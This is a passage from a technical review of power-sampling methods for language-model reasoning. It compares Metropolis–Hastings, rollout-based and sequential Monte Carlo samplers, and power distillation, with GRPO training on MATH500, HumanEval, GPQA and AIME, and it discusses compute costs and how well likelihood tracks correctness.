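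N·T/(4B) = 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) ≈ 8.8

where 679 is the average length of their traces on MATH500. The formula replaces the sum over blocks with a smooth approximation, which is rough for a trace that fills only three and a half of them. Adding up the blocks one at a time, at lengths of 192, 384, 576 and finally 679 tokens, gives about 9,200 rewritten tokens, or 13 to 14 times an ordinary sample.

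The delay a user would notice is larger still. *Power-SMC* (2026), which proposes a faster sampler, reports that the Metropolis–Hastings method took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling on four models. One reason is that each proposal must wait for the decision on the previous one. Some of the time is due to software. *mh-llm*, an independent implementation on PyPI built on the vLLM library, cut a MATH500 run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30 hours with the original code to under one hour on a B200 graphics processor.

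Karan and Du estimate that power sampling on a set of problems takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO over a set of the same size with eight traces per problem, and that real GRPO runs usually take more because they use 16 traces and larger sets. This comparison is fair for a single benchmark run, but training happens once, while the sampler generates extra tokens for every question. One pass over the 7,500 MATH training problems with 16 traces each produces 120,000 traces, and the sampler's extra tokens would match that total after roughly 10,000 to 15,000 questions. That count excludes the compute for updating the weights, and training may take many passes.

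### Scores against models trained with GRPO

Two of the three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, are base models. The third, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is instruction-tuned, although Karan and Du count it as a base model. For comparison, they used GRPO versions of all three, trained on the MATH training problems. Only MATH500 resembles this training data. Besides HumanEval and GPQA, they ran AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests such as film reviews and help with emails. Its score is how often GPT-4-turbo, acting as judge, picks the model's answer over its own, adjusted for length. The table gives all scores in percent.

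| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| | GRPO on MATH | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
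| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| | GRPO on MATH | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| | GRPO on MATH | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers 87% of the accuracy gap between the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its GRPO version, while low temperature alone recovers 67%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures are 86% and 54%. These are large shares for a method that doesn't change the weights, but most of the recovery comes from low temperature, which needs no extra compute. The resampling steps add 5.8 points of accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 7.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, and they account for all of the extra compute.

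Outside mathematics, power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval for both Qwen models, by six problems out of 164 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by ten on Qwen2.5-7B. A six-problem lead is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The GRPO models were also trained only on mathematics, so their HumanEval scores measure how well training on MATH transfers to programming, not what reinforcement learning on programming problems would have achieved. On GPQA, power sampling comes within two questions of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but closes only about half of the gap on Qwen2.5-7B. The AlpacaEval scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are too low to be very informative, since a model that wins 2 or 3% of comparisons is hardly answering the requests.

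The most striking margins in the table come from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but they are the least informative about reasoning RL. GRPO added only three correct answers out of 500 on MATH500 and lowered the model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, although Karan and Du chose the training settings to avoid instability and report that the model converged to an improvement. Their claim that power sampling beats GRPO by up to 59.8 points on HumanEval compares 73.2% with that 13.4%. Any reasonable way of sampling the original model would have beaten GRPO by a wide margin, and low temperature alone reached 58.5%. The win over GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini is therefore weak evidence on whether sampling can replace reasoning RL, although the 14.7 points that power sampling gained over low temperature are still a result about sampling.

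### How well the scores hold up

With ordinary sampling, Karan and Du report identical scores for the two Qwen models on HumanEval (32.9%) and GPQA (27.8%), and nearly identical scores on MATH500 (49.6% and 49.8%). The MATH500 result is odd because one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specializes in mathematics. Later measurements match Karan and Du's MATH500 score for that model but not for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues reran ordinary sampling eight times on each model and obtained 50.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Talwar and colleagues obtained 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. If 35.9% is the right starting point and the other scores in Karan and Du's table hold, power sampling recovers 91% of the gap and low temperature recovers 71%. Both methods then look better, but the share of the gap that only power sampling recovers shrinks from about 32% to about 20%.

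Zhou and colleagues also reran low temperature and the same Metropolis–Hastings sampler on all three models, as baselines for a variant of their own. They kept ten steps per block, raised α to 5 on HumanEval, and doubled the block size and maximum length on GPQA. The quantity to compare is the number of points that the resampling steps add to low temperature:

| Model | Measured by | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
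|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Karan and Du | +5.8 | +6.1 | +3.6 |
| | Zhou and colleagues | +4.8 | +4.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Karan and Du | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.5 |
| | Zhou and colleagues | +5.1 | +2.5 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Karan and Du | +3.0 | +14.7 | +7.1 |
| | Zhou and colleagues | +3.8 | +2.7 | −0.7 |

In the rerun, the gain on competition mathematics holds up, the gain on code is real but much smaller, and the gain on the science questions disappears. Low temperature did considerably better on HumanEval than in the original results, scoring 62.2% for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and 64.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the sampler had less room to improve on it. Ordinary sampling from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 40.5% on HumanEval, nearly twice the figure in Karan and Du's table. Differences in prompts or in how the program extracts code from an answer could explain a discrepancy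 of that size. Each average in the rerun includes all eight runs, so chance is a less likely explanation for its numbers than for the originals.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the Metropolis–Hastings sampler improved only slightly on low temperature for Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer base model. Low temperature raised its MATH500 score from 58.5% to 77.3%, and the sampler reached 79.5%. On the 2026 AIME papers, the sampler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 4.8% to 9.5%. Where the base model almost never finds a solution, sampling its likelier traces more often still leaves most problems unsolved.

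### Likelihoods, lengths and repeated attempts

Karan and Du also compared the traces that power sampling and GRPO produce. For the MATH500 answers from ordinary sampling, power sampling and GRPO, they computed the average log-probability per token under the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so that long and short answers are comparable. Power sampling shifted the distribution towards higher likelihood but kept a noticeable spread. The GRPO answers were bunched tightly at the top, above most of the power-sampled ones. They also measured the base model's confidence by how little entropy (uncertainty) its next-token predictions had along each answer. On that measure, the GRPO and power-sampled answers had similarly high confidence.

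GRPO had therefore not taught this model to write text that was improbable under its base model. That fits the reweighting explanation, and sharpening in particular. But an average over 671 tokens can hide a few decisive ones. If reinforcement learning made the model choose a method by writing one token that had a probability of 0.001 under the base model, the average log-probability would fall by only about 0.01. The tokens that matter may be few. In the Olmo and Qwen3 models described above, Wang and colleagues found the largest differences between base and RL-trained versions in the first two tokens. Karan and Du also note in a footnote to their conference slides that the extent to which sharpening dominates can depend on the setting.

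The traces were also of similar length. On MATH500, ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens, GRPO 671 and power sampling 679. Karan and Du find the increase under power sampling surprising, since nothing in the sampler encourages longer answers. If anything, one would expect shorter answers, because longer traces have lower sequence likelihoods. GRPO had lengthened the answers by about 12%, to perhaps a page. The comparison did not include models that write several thousand tokens for such a problem, as the recent Olmo base model already does.

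In one published example, the task is to find the number from 0 to 17 that leaves the same remainder as −11,213,141 on division by 18. The power-sampled answer divides 11,213,141 by 18, finds a remainder of 5 and subtracts it from 18 to get 13, which is correct. The GRPO answer adds up the digits, using a rule that works for division by 9 but not 18, and gets 4. In a programming example, the GRPO version of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct has to select strings that start with a given prefix, but it checks for the prefix written twice. Karan and Du chose these cases to illustrate differences, so the examples don't show how often either model makes such mistakes.

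Pass@k is the chance that at least one of a model's k attempts is correct. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the GRPO curve starts high and flattens as k grows, because many of the attempts are alike. Power sampling does better than GRPO for every k above 1, and better than the base model until k is large, where those two curves meet. Results on GPQA are similar, and GRPO falls behind even at small k. On HumanEval, GRPO keeps its lead over the base model until about 16 attempts, possibly because a programming problem can have many correct solutions. Karan and Du used α = 1.67 instead of 4 for the power-sampling curve on HumanEval, because the milder setting gave slightly better results at small k.

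The two curves meet at large k, as expected from reweighting. With enough attempts, ordinary sampling from the base model solves the same share of problems, but power sampling gets there in fewer attempts. Each power-sampled attempt, however, uses as many tokens as roughly 9 to 14 ordinary ones. Where a checker such as a set of unit tests is available, the fair comparison for one power-sampled attempt is therefore the base model's pass@9 or higher. Without a checker, the choice has to be based on likelihoods. Best-of-N is a simpler way to do that, but Karan and Du's table has no best-of-N score at an equal number of tokens.

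## Faster samplers, and whether they reach the power distribution

Early in 2026, two research groups designed faster samplers for the power distribution, the same target as Karan and Du's sampler, and both report similar or better accuracy. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods reaches that distribution with a realistic amount of computation. If they are right, the gains in accuracy are real, but the theory behind the samplers doesn't explain them.

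### The factor that low temperature leaves out

Low-temperature sampling gives each candidate token x a weight of p(x)^α. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the power distribution gives the token the same weight multiplied by one more factor, ζ (zeta):

weight of x ∝ p(x)^α · ζ(x), with ζ(x) = Σ p(continuation | x)^α

The sum runs over every way of finishing the trace after x. ζ equals 1 when the model has only one possible continuation, and it shrinks as the model spreads its probability over more of them. In the two-token example with α = 2, token a has a single continuation, so its ζ is 1. Token b has two equally likely continuations, so its ζ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Multiplying the low-temperature weights of 0.194 and 0.314 by these factors gives the power distribution's weights, 0.194 and 0.157. At the last token of a trace, nothing remains to be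 written, so ζ is 1 for every candidate and the two methods agree.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that answers "what is 2 + 2" either by planning, with probability 0.4, or by guessing, with probability 0.6. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. At α = 4, ζ is 0.81 after "plan" and 0.13 after "guess". Low-temperature sampling ignores ζ, so the model plans only 16.5% of the time, compared with 55% under the power distribution. The chance of a right answer is 71% for the unaltered model, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution. Like Karan and Du's argument about planning, the example assumes that the better strategy has the more predictable continuation.

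ζ depends on text that the model has not written yet, so no cheap adjustment of the next-token probabilities can replace it. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, make this exact. For any two candidate tokens, the odds under the power distribution differ from the odds at low temperature by a factor that depends only on α and the Rényi entropies of the two sets of continuations. Rényi entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when only one outcome is possible. Two models could assign identical probabilities to the next token and differ completely in what follows. A rule that uses only next-token probabilities has to treat these models alike, but the power distribution does not. A sampler must therefore either look ahead or correct its choices afterwards.

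### Looking ahead with rollouts

Ji and colleagues look ahead. Nobody can add up all the continuations, but ζ(x) also equals the average of p(continuation)^(α−1) over continuations that the base model itself writes. The program can therefore estimate ζ by having the model write a few continuations, called rollouts, and averaging their likelihoods raised to the power 3 (for α = 4). Doing this for every token would be very slow, so the practical version works in blocks of 192 tokens:

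1. The base model writes several candidates for the next block, and the program keeps the eight likeliest.
2. The model writes eight rollouts after each of these blocks, up to a limited length.
3. The program estimates ζ for each block, combines it with the block's own likelihood raised to the power α, and draws one block according to the results.

The model can write the rollouts in parallel, which saves most of the time. The probability of a block is a ratio of averages, which has a bias of order 1/M with M rollouts even if each average is unbiased. The jackknife, an old statistical technique, reduces this bias to order 1/M² by recomputing the probabilities with each rollout left out in turn and combining the results. Without this correction, accuracy fell by 4.29% on average across three models and three tests.

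The table compares the method with GRPO models trained on the MATH problems. All scores are percentages.

| Base model | MATH500, rollouts | MATH500, GRPO | HumanEval, rollouts | HumanEval, GRPO | GPQA, rollouts | GPQA, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 56.1 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.8 | 78.5 | 60.4 | 53.7 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 46.4 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 52.4 | 36.4 | 33.3 |

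Ji and colleagues summarise this as matching or surpassing GRPO. On MATH500, the test closest to GRPO's training data, their sampler is about three points behind GRPO on every model, recovering 87%, 91% and 78% of the gap between the base model and GRPO. The DeepSeek result is the most informative because low temperature added only 0.4 points, so almost all of the 10-point gain came from the sampler.

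For the two Qwen models, the scores for ordinary sampling, low temperature, Metropolis–Hastings and GRPO match Karan and Du's to the last digit, so Ji and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the scores for their own sampler come from a different set-up. This matters most on HumanEval, where low temperature did much better in Zhou and colleagues' rerun. On MATH500, a majority vote over 16 sampled answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9%, above both Ji and colleagues' sampler and GRPO.

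The claimed speedup of more than tenfold matches the most favourable case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, where a question took 0.22 minutes instead of 2.5. The speedup was smallest for DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA, at 2.5 times (0.25 minutes instead of 0.63). Both samplers produced traces of about the same length. The new sampler added only one point on MATH500 for a DeepSeek model already trained with GRPO, as one would expect if GRPO had already done most of the available sharpening.

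### Carrying a population of partial traces

Power-SMC corrects its choices afterwards instead of looking ahead. It uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of methods that keep many unfinished samples and periodically discard the worst. The model writes N traces in parallel at temperature 1/α. Power-SMC gives each trace a weight and, after every token, multiplies it by z, the same quantity that decides which rewrites the Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepts. A trace therefore loses weight wherever the model's predictions are spread out.

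The program also tracks the effective sample size. To compute it, the program rescales the weights to sum to 1, then divides 1 by the sum of their squares. Four traces with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. When it drops below a threshold, the program resamples by copying traces with high weights, dropping those with low weights and resetting all the weights to be equal. At the end, the program returns one trace, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight.

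In the two-token example, 38% of the traces start with a and 62% with b after the first step. The second step leaves the weight of the a traces unchanged and halves that of the b traces. The a traces then hold 55% of the total weight, which is the correct share. The method works here because plenty of a traces are still in the population when the second step corrects the weights.

*Power-SMC* proves that 1/α is the best temperature for writing the traces, because z then doesn't depend on which token the model drew. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) calculate that at temperature 1 with α = 4, random draws alone would push the log-weights of two traces about 37 apart within 64 tokens, giving one trace almost all the weight. Tomihari and Sato prove that the best choice is instead the power distribution's own next-token probabilities, ζ included. The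 results differ because the proofs use different targets for an unfinished trace. Power-SMC scores it by its own likelihood so far, whereas Tomihari and Sato score it by the combined weight of all its possible completions.

Applying the full exponent from the first token can make the weights uneven before the traces differ in approach. Power-SMC therefore raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the opening tokens, with a correction that leaves the final target unchanged.

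On MATH500, Power-SMC scored 71.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 76.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about a point above the Metropolis–Hastings scores. It took 1.61 and 1.46 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28.3 and 18.2 times for Metropolis–Hastings. The wait is short because a graphics processor can extend many traces at once. However, the published scores use 64 traces, so the model writes up to 64 tokens for each one it returns, several times as many as the Metropolis–Hastings sampler needs. This extra computation would be a burden for a company serving many users, though one user with an idle processor would hardly notice it.

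### Do the samplers converge?

All three samplers would produce exact samples from the power distribution if they ran forever. Talwar and colleagues argue that in practice each one keeps the most likely text and discards the rest, almost regardless of α.

For Metropolis–Hastings, they ran 400 steps and compared the chain with a greedy hill climber that drops the correction for uneven proposals. As α grew, the chain behaved more like the hill climber and stopped moving once it had found likely text. They attribute this to the likelihood ratio, which far outweighs the correction when raised to the power α. But Karan and Du draw proposals at temperature 1/α, so the correction cancels everything except the z terms. The chain can still get stuck, because products of z over hundreds of tokens also differ enormously, but the argument as stated better fits proposals drawn at a temperature that doesn't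 depend on α.

The rollout method has a similar problem, because the log-likelihoods of rollouts hundreds of tokens long can differ by hundreds. At α = 4, a difference of only 10 gives the likelier rollout e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times the weight. The average over eight rollouts is then effectively the best rollout's weight divided by eight, and the program picks whichever block has the likeliest rollout. The guarantee that the bias is of order 1/M² is weak here, because its constant grows exponentially with rollout length in the worst case that Ji and colleagues analyse.

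Other rollouts probably have some influence, because Ji and colleagues report that they never saw a negative probability and that the jackknife correction improved accuracy. If a single rollout decided everything, the correction would give one block a probability of 1.875 and the other −0.875 when leaving out that rollout changed the choice of block, and would have no effect when it didn't.

The evidence against Power-SMC is the most direct. With 64 traces and α = 4, Talwar and colleagues saw the effective sample size fall from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, all 64 traces descended from only six distinct beginnings. On one MATH500 question, the likelihoods of Power-SMC's samples fell in the same narrow band whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, although the power distribution should shift towards likelier text as α rises.

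Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Power-SMC*, measured a milder decline with 16 traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the effective sample size was 56% of the population. But their grading of all 16 finished traces also suggests a lack of variety. The sampler returned a correct answer on 79.2% of 250 MATH500 problems, and at least one of the 16 traces was correct on 82.4%. Sixteen independent attempts would normally solve many more problems than a single attempt.

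### The Best-of-N control

If the samplers only search for likely text, a cruder search should work as well. Talwar and colleagues tested three versions of Best-of-N, each using 16 low-temperature traces. The first picks the finished trace with the highest total log-likelihood, and the second picks the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token. The third, Best-of-N with resampling, pauses every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely partial traces and copies them to refill the population. It resembles Power-SMC but doesn't use importance weights or include α in its selection rule.

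| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
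| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | – | – | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500 with the base model, Best-of-N with resampling gains 6.9 points over low temperature and Power-SMC gains 7.5, a difference of three problems out of 500. Both methods get their gains from the model's own likelihoods, but the exact weights of the power distribution contribute little to the score. On GPQA, copying likely beginnings lowered scores on all three models by 1.7 to 2.9 points compared with low temperature, and Power-SMC did not help much either.

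Choosing by total log-likelihood did worse on the base model than a single low-temperature trace. Unlike an average, a total favours short traces. Tomihari and Sato also chose by average, and they compared token use, which Karan and Du's table did not. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler scored 71.4% and used 13 or 14 times the tokens of an ordinary sample. The best of four low-temperature traces scored 75.6% with four times the tokens. The same selection from four traces drawn at temperature 1 reached only 68.0%, so both the low temperature and the selection contribute.

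This disagrees with one finding from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues. Across eleven measurements, the sampler's final weights did not favour correct traces, and they conclude that ranking finished answers by model probability should not be expected to help. However, their traces had survived repeated copying and probably shared most of their text, leaving few differences to rank them by. The successful experiments ranked traces that the model had written independently.

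### Training a model towards the power distribution

The control doesn't show whether true samples from the power distribution would be better than what these searches find. To test this, Talwar and colleagues trained models to produce such samples. Their method, Power-RLOO, is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the base model's log-likelihood as the reward, so its optimum is the power distribution. RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out, a training rule that compares each trace's reward with the average reward of the other traces for the same question.

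The model in training always samples at temperature 1/α, so it has the p^α part of the weight from the start. The small set of trainable parameters that the method adds has to learn only (1/α)·log ζ, the part that depends on the future. At first, the rule in effect favours tokens after which the model's predictions are less uncertain than usual. Training used α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, with 200 steps at each. The training loss equals the distance from the power distribution minus a constant that nobody can compute, so it can be used to track progress but not to measure the remaining distance.

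Power-RLOO gave the best scores on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, where Best-of-N reached 36.5%. (The paper's commentary states that Best-of-N won on GPQA, but its table shows the opposite.) The GPQA lead is about nine questions out of 198 from one training run, so it is suggestive at best. On Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Power-RLOO reached 43.6% on MATH500, three points below Power-SMC. Qwen2.5-7B, the one true base model, collapsed into very short answers, so it has no score. Overall, getting closer to the power distribution did not reliably improve accuracy, and it ruined the base model's answers, which cruder searches had improved.

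On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mild sharpening (training towards α = 1.5) also raised pass@k at large k above the original model's, while higher values of α lowered it. This can happen if correct traces for hard problems are rare but more likely than competing traces. For example, if the success rate on a problem rises from 0.5% to 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 27% to 73%. Strong sharpening loses this benefit because the attempts become too alike. Talwar and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the model already had knowledge it rarely used. Training did not reward correctness, so that reading is reasonable, though it rests on one instruction-tuned model and one test.

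### Moving the sampler's work into the weights

Training can also remove the need to run a sampler for every question. Tomihari and Sato used the Metropolis–Hastings sampler with Qwen2.5-Math-7B to generate traces for 500 MATH training problems, then trained the same model to imitate those traces, including the incorrect ones. The model's MATH500 score rose from 50.8% to 64.3% under ordinary sampling. At low temperature it rose from 68.3% to 72.2%, slightly above the sampler's 71.4%.

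Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues do the sampling during training, in a method they call on-policy power distillation. The model being trained writes 16 traces per question in blocks of 64 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block, and the program drops and copies traces as in Power-SMC. It then updates the model's parameters to make the finished traces more probable, weighting each trace by a value derived from the frozen copy's probabilities. Training took 300 steps with two GSM8K questions each and used no reference answers.

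On 250 MATH500 problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one low-temperature trace and 79.2% with the 16-trace sampler. After training, the model scored 78.4% with one trace, a gain of 11.6 points compared with the sampler's 12.4. Running the sampler on the trained model raised the score only to 80.0%.

The trained models did not reach the power distribution either. Training reduced one estimate of their distance from it by 22% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found that training had sharpened the next-token probabilities of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by an exponent of at most 2.02. An exponent of 4 would match the original model at temperature 0.25. Most of the sampler's gain evidently doesn't require reaching the power distribution.

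These results weaken the case for crediting GRPO's gains to the checker that marks answers right or wrong, because power distillation produced gains of a similar size using only questions and the model's own probabilities. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, with 300 steps and 9,600 traces for each method, power distillation scored 78.3% on MATH500 and 14.2% on AIME, while GRPO scored 74.5% and 8.8%. The GRPO run was tiny, though, and 39% of its groups of 16 traces gave no signal because they were all right or all wrong. Both trained models were also tested at temperature 1. Lowering the untrained model's temperature added 13 points on MATH500, bringing it to about 78.5%, level with power distillation and above GRPO.

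Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call power distillation and GRPO complementary, but their results make this doubtful. Distillation added 9.25 points on MATH500 to a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model already trained with GRPO, but distillation alone brought the original model to the same final score, 73.25%. On GSM8K, distillation alone reached 86.5%, compared with 79.4% for GRPO followed by distillation. The combination did better only on AIME, with 60 problems, where it scored 12.9% compared with 10.8% for either method alone.

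Models trained only on mathematics questions also improved by 3.5 to 5.3 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, which suggests that they acquired a general tendency to write more probable text rather than solutions to particular problems. So a lasting change in the weights does not by itself show new learning, even if it helps on new tasks.

On AIME, the share of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base solved at least once in four attempts rose from 16.7% to 26.7% after power distillation. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that a similar rise on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not come from choosing among the untrained model's answers. Four attempts are too few to establish that. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will miss it in all four attempts 81% of the time, so the same rise could occur if the model wrote traces it already produces modestly more often.

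## Sharpening compared with rewarding correct answers

Power distillation raised scores about as much as a small GRPO run did, without checking any answers. A model's own likelihood can replace a checker only if likelier traces are also more often correct. Suppose a model can answer a question with three traces, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only one of them is correct. Sharpening with α = 2 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A reward with a β of about 0.72 in the KL-penalty formula instead multiplies the correct trace's probability by 4 before rescaling.

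| Correct trace's probability | After sharpening | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Rewarding correct answers helps in every row because the reward depends directly on correctness, while sharpening helps only in the first row, where the correct trace is also the most likely.

### When likelihood tracks correctness

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive how accuracy changes as α rises:

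rate of change of P = P · (1 − P) · δ

P is the chance that a trace from the power distribution is correct. δ is the average log-likelihood of the correct traces minus that of the wrong ones, weighted by each trace's current probability. In the example, δ starts at +0.67 if the correct trace has probability 0.5 and at −0.25 if it has probability 0.3. The factor P(1 − P) is close to zero when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so slightly more sharpening has little effect on problems that are much too hard for the model. Tomihari and Sato express the same condition as a covariance between correctness and log-likelihood.

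δ itself changes with α, so sharpening can help at first and then hurt. Take a correct trace with probability 0.30, a wrong one with 0.35, and 35 other wrong traces with 0.01 each. Accuracy rises from 30% at α = 1 to 42% at α = 2, because the 35 unlikely traces lose almost all their probability. It then falls to 35% at α = 4 and 23% at α = 8 as the likeliest wrong trace pulls ahead.

Xiao and colleagues ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler on 20 MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the best α differs between problems. One problem reached its best accuracy only at α = 16, while another was already at 100% at α = 2. Compared with choosing the best α for each problem, using α = 2 for every problem lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, and using α = 4 lowered it by 17. These losses are probably somewhat overestimated, because the highest of five noisy estimates is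 often too high by chance.

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured how often likelihood and correctness agree, using eight decoding methods, six benchmarks and models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families. When they pooled all the MATH500 problems, likelier traces from Qwen3-8B-Base were correct much more often. The link was weaker but still positive on GPQA and HumanEval, and negative on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

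A pooled correlation between likelihood and correctness can arise simply because a model is confident on easy problems and unsure on hard ones, but sharpening only moves probability between traces for the same problem. Zenn and Geiping therefore also drew 32 low-temperature traces per problem and measured the correlation within each problem. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and their average was positive only on MATH500. They tended to be more positive on problems that the model usually got right. Low temperature removes many unlikely traces, which may weaken the correlations. Still, most of the favourable results for sharpening come from MATH500, so they may not carry over to other subjects.

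### Four objectives in one training procedure

Comparisons between a sampler and a GRPO model mix up two differences: the signal (likelihood or correctness) and the method (search or training). Mittal and colleagues separate them by putting both signals through the same reinforcement learning code. Changing the reward and the KL penalty gives four objectives:

| Objective | Reward | KL penalty | Result of perfect training |
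|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | correct answer | none | only correct traces |
| Tilted sampling | correct answer | distance from the power distribution, times β | power distribution, with correct traces multiplied by e^(1/β) |
| Distribution sharpening | starting model's log-likelihood | none | the single likeliest trace |
| Tempered sampling | none | distance from the power distribution | the power distribution |

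All three starting models were instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained for 500 steps on the MATH problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 trained for 1,000 steps on the DeepScaleR dataset. Mittal and colleagues also tried power sampling with the *mh-llm* code and beam search, neither of which involved training. Their beam search looked for the most likely trace by keeping the four most likely partial traces at each step.

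They tested the 3B models on MATH500 and Minerva Math, another set of quantitative problems. They tested the 4B model on the harder AIME and HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved in one attempt.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
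|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 58.3 | 23.0 | 38.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 30.7 | 46.3 | 19.3 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Sharpening by training, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 12.2 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Sharpening by training, end of run | 19.6 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
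| Task reward, end of run | 66.9 | 27.2 | 51.5 | 19.2 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, power sampling, beam search and training with a task reward score within four points of one another. Power sampling achieves 87% of the gain from task-reward training. With Llama, it achieves 61% of the gain on MATH500 and all of the gain on Minerva.

On AIME and HMMT, by contrast, power sampling and beam search score below ordinary sampling in five of six comparisons. The exception is beam search on AIME 2024, which is half a point ahead. Training on the task reward added 11.4, 4.6 and 7.2 points. One would expect this from the rule for δ, because if the model usually fails, its most likely trace is often wrong, and favouring likely traces can do little to improve accuracy.

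Part of power sampling's deficit probably comes from a fault in its code. At α = 1 the power distribution is the model's own distribution, so the sampler should match ordinary sampling. But it scored 47.7% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where ordinary sampling scored 58.3%, and 22.4% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, where ordinary sampling scored 29.5%. Raising α from 1 to 4 in the same code increased the AIME 2024 score by 5.2 points, so a sampler without the fault might at least match ordinary sampling on the hard tests. The beam search results don't depend on that code, and beam search gained almost nothing on the hard tests.

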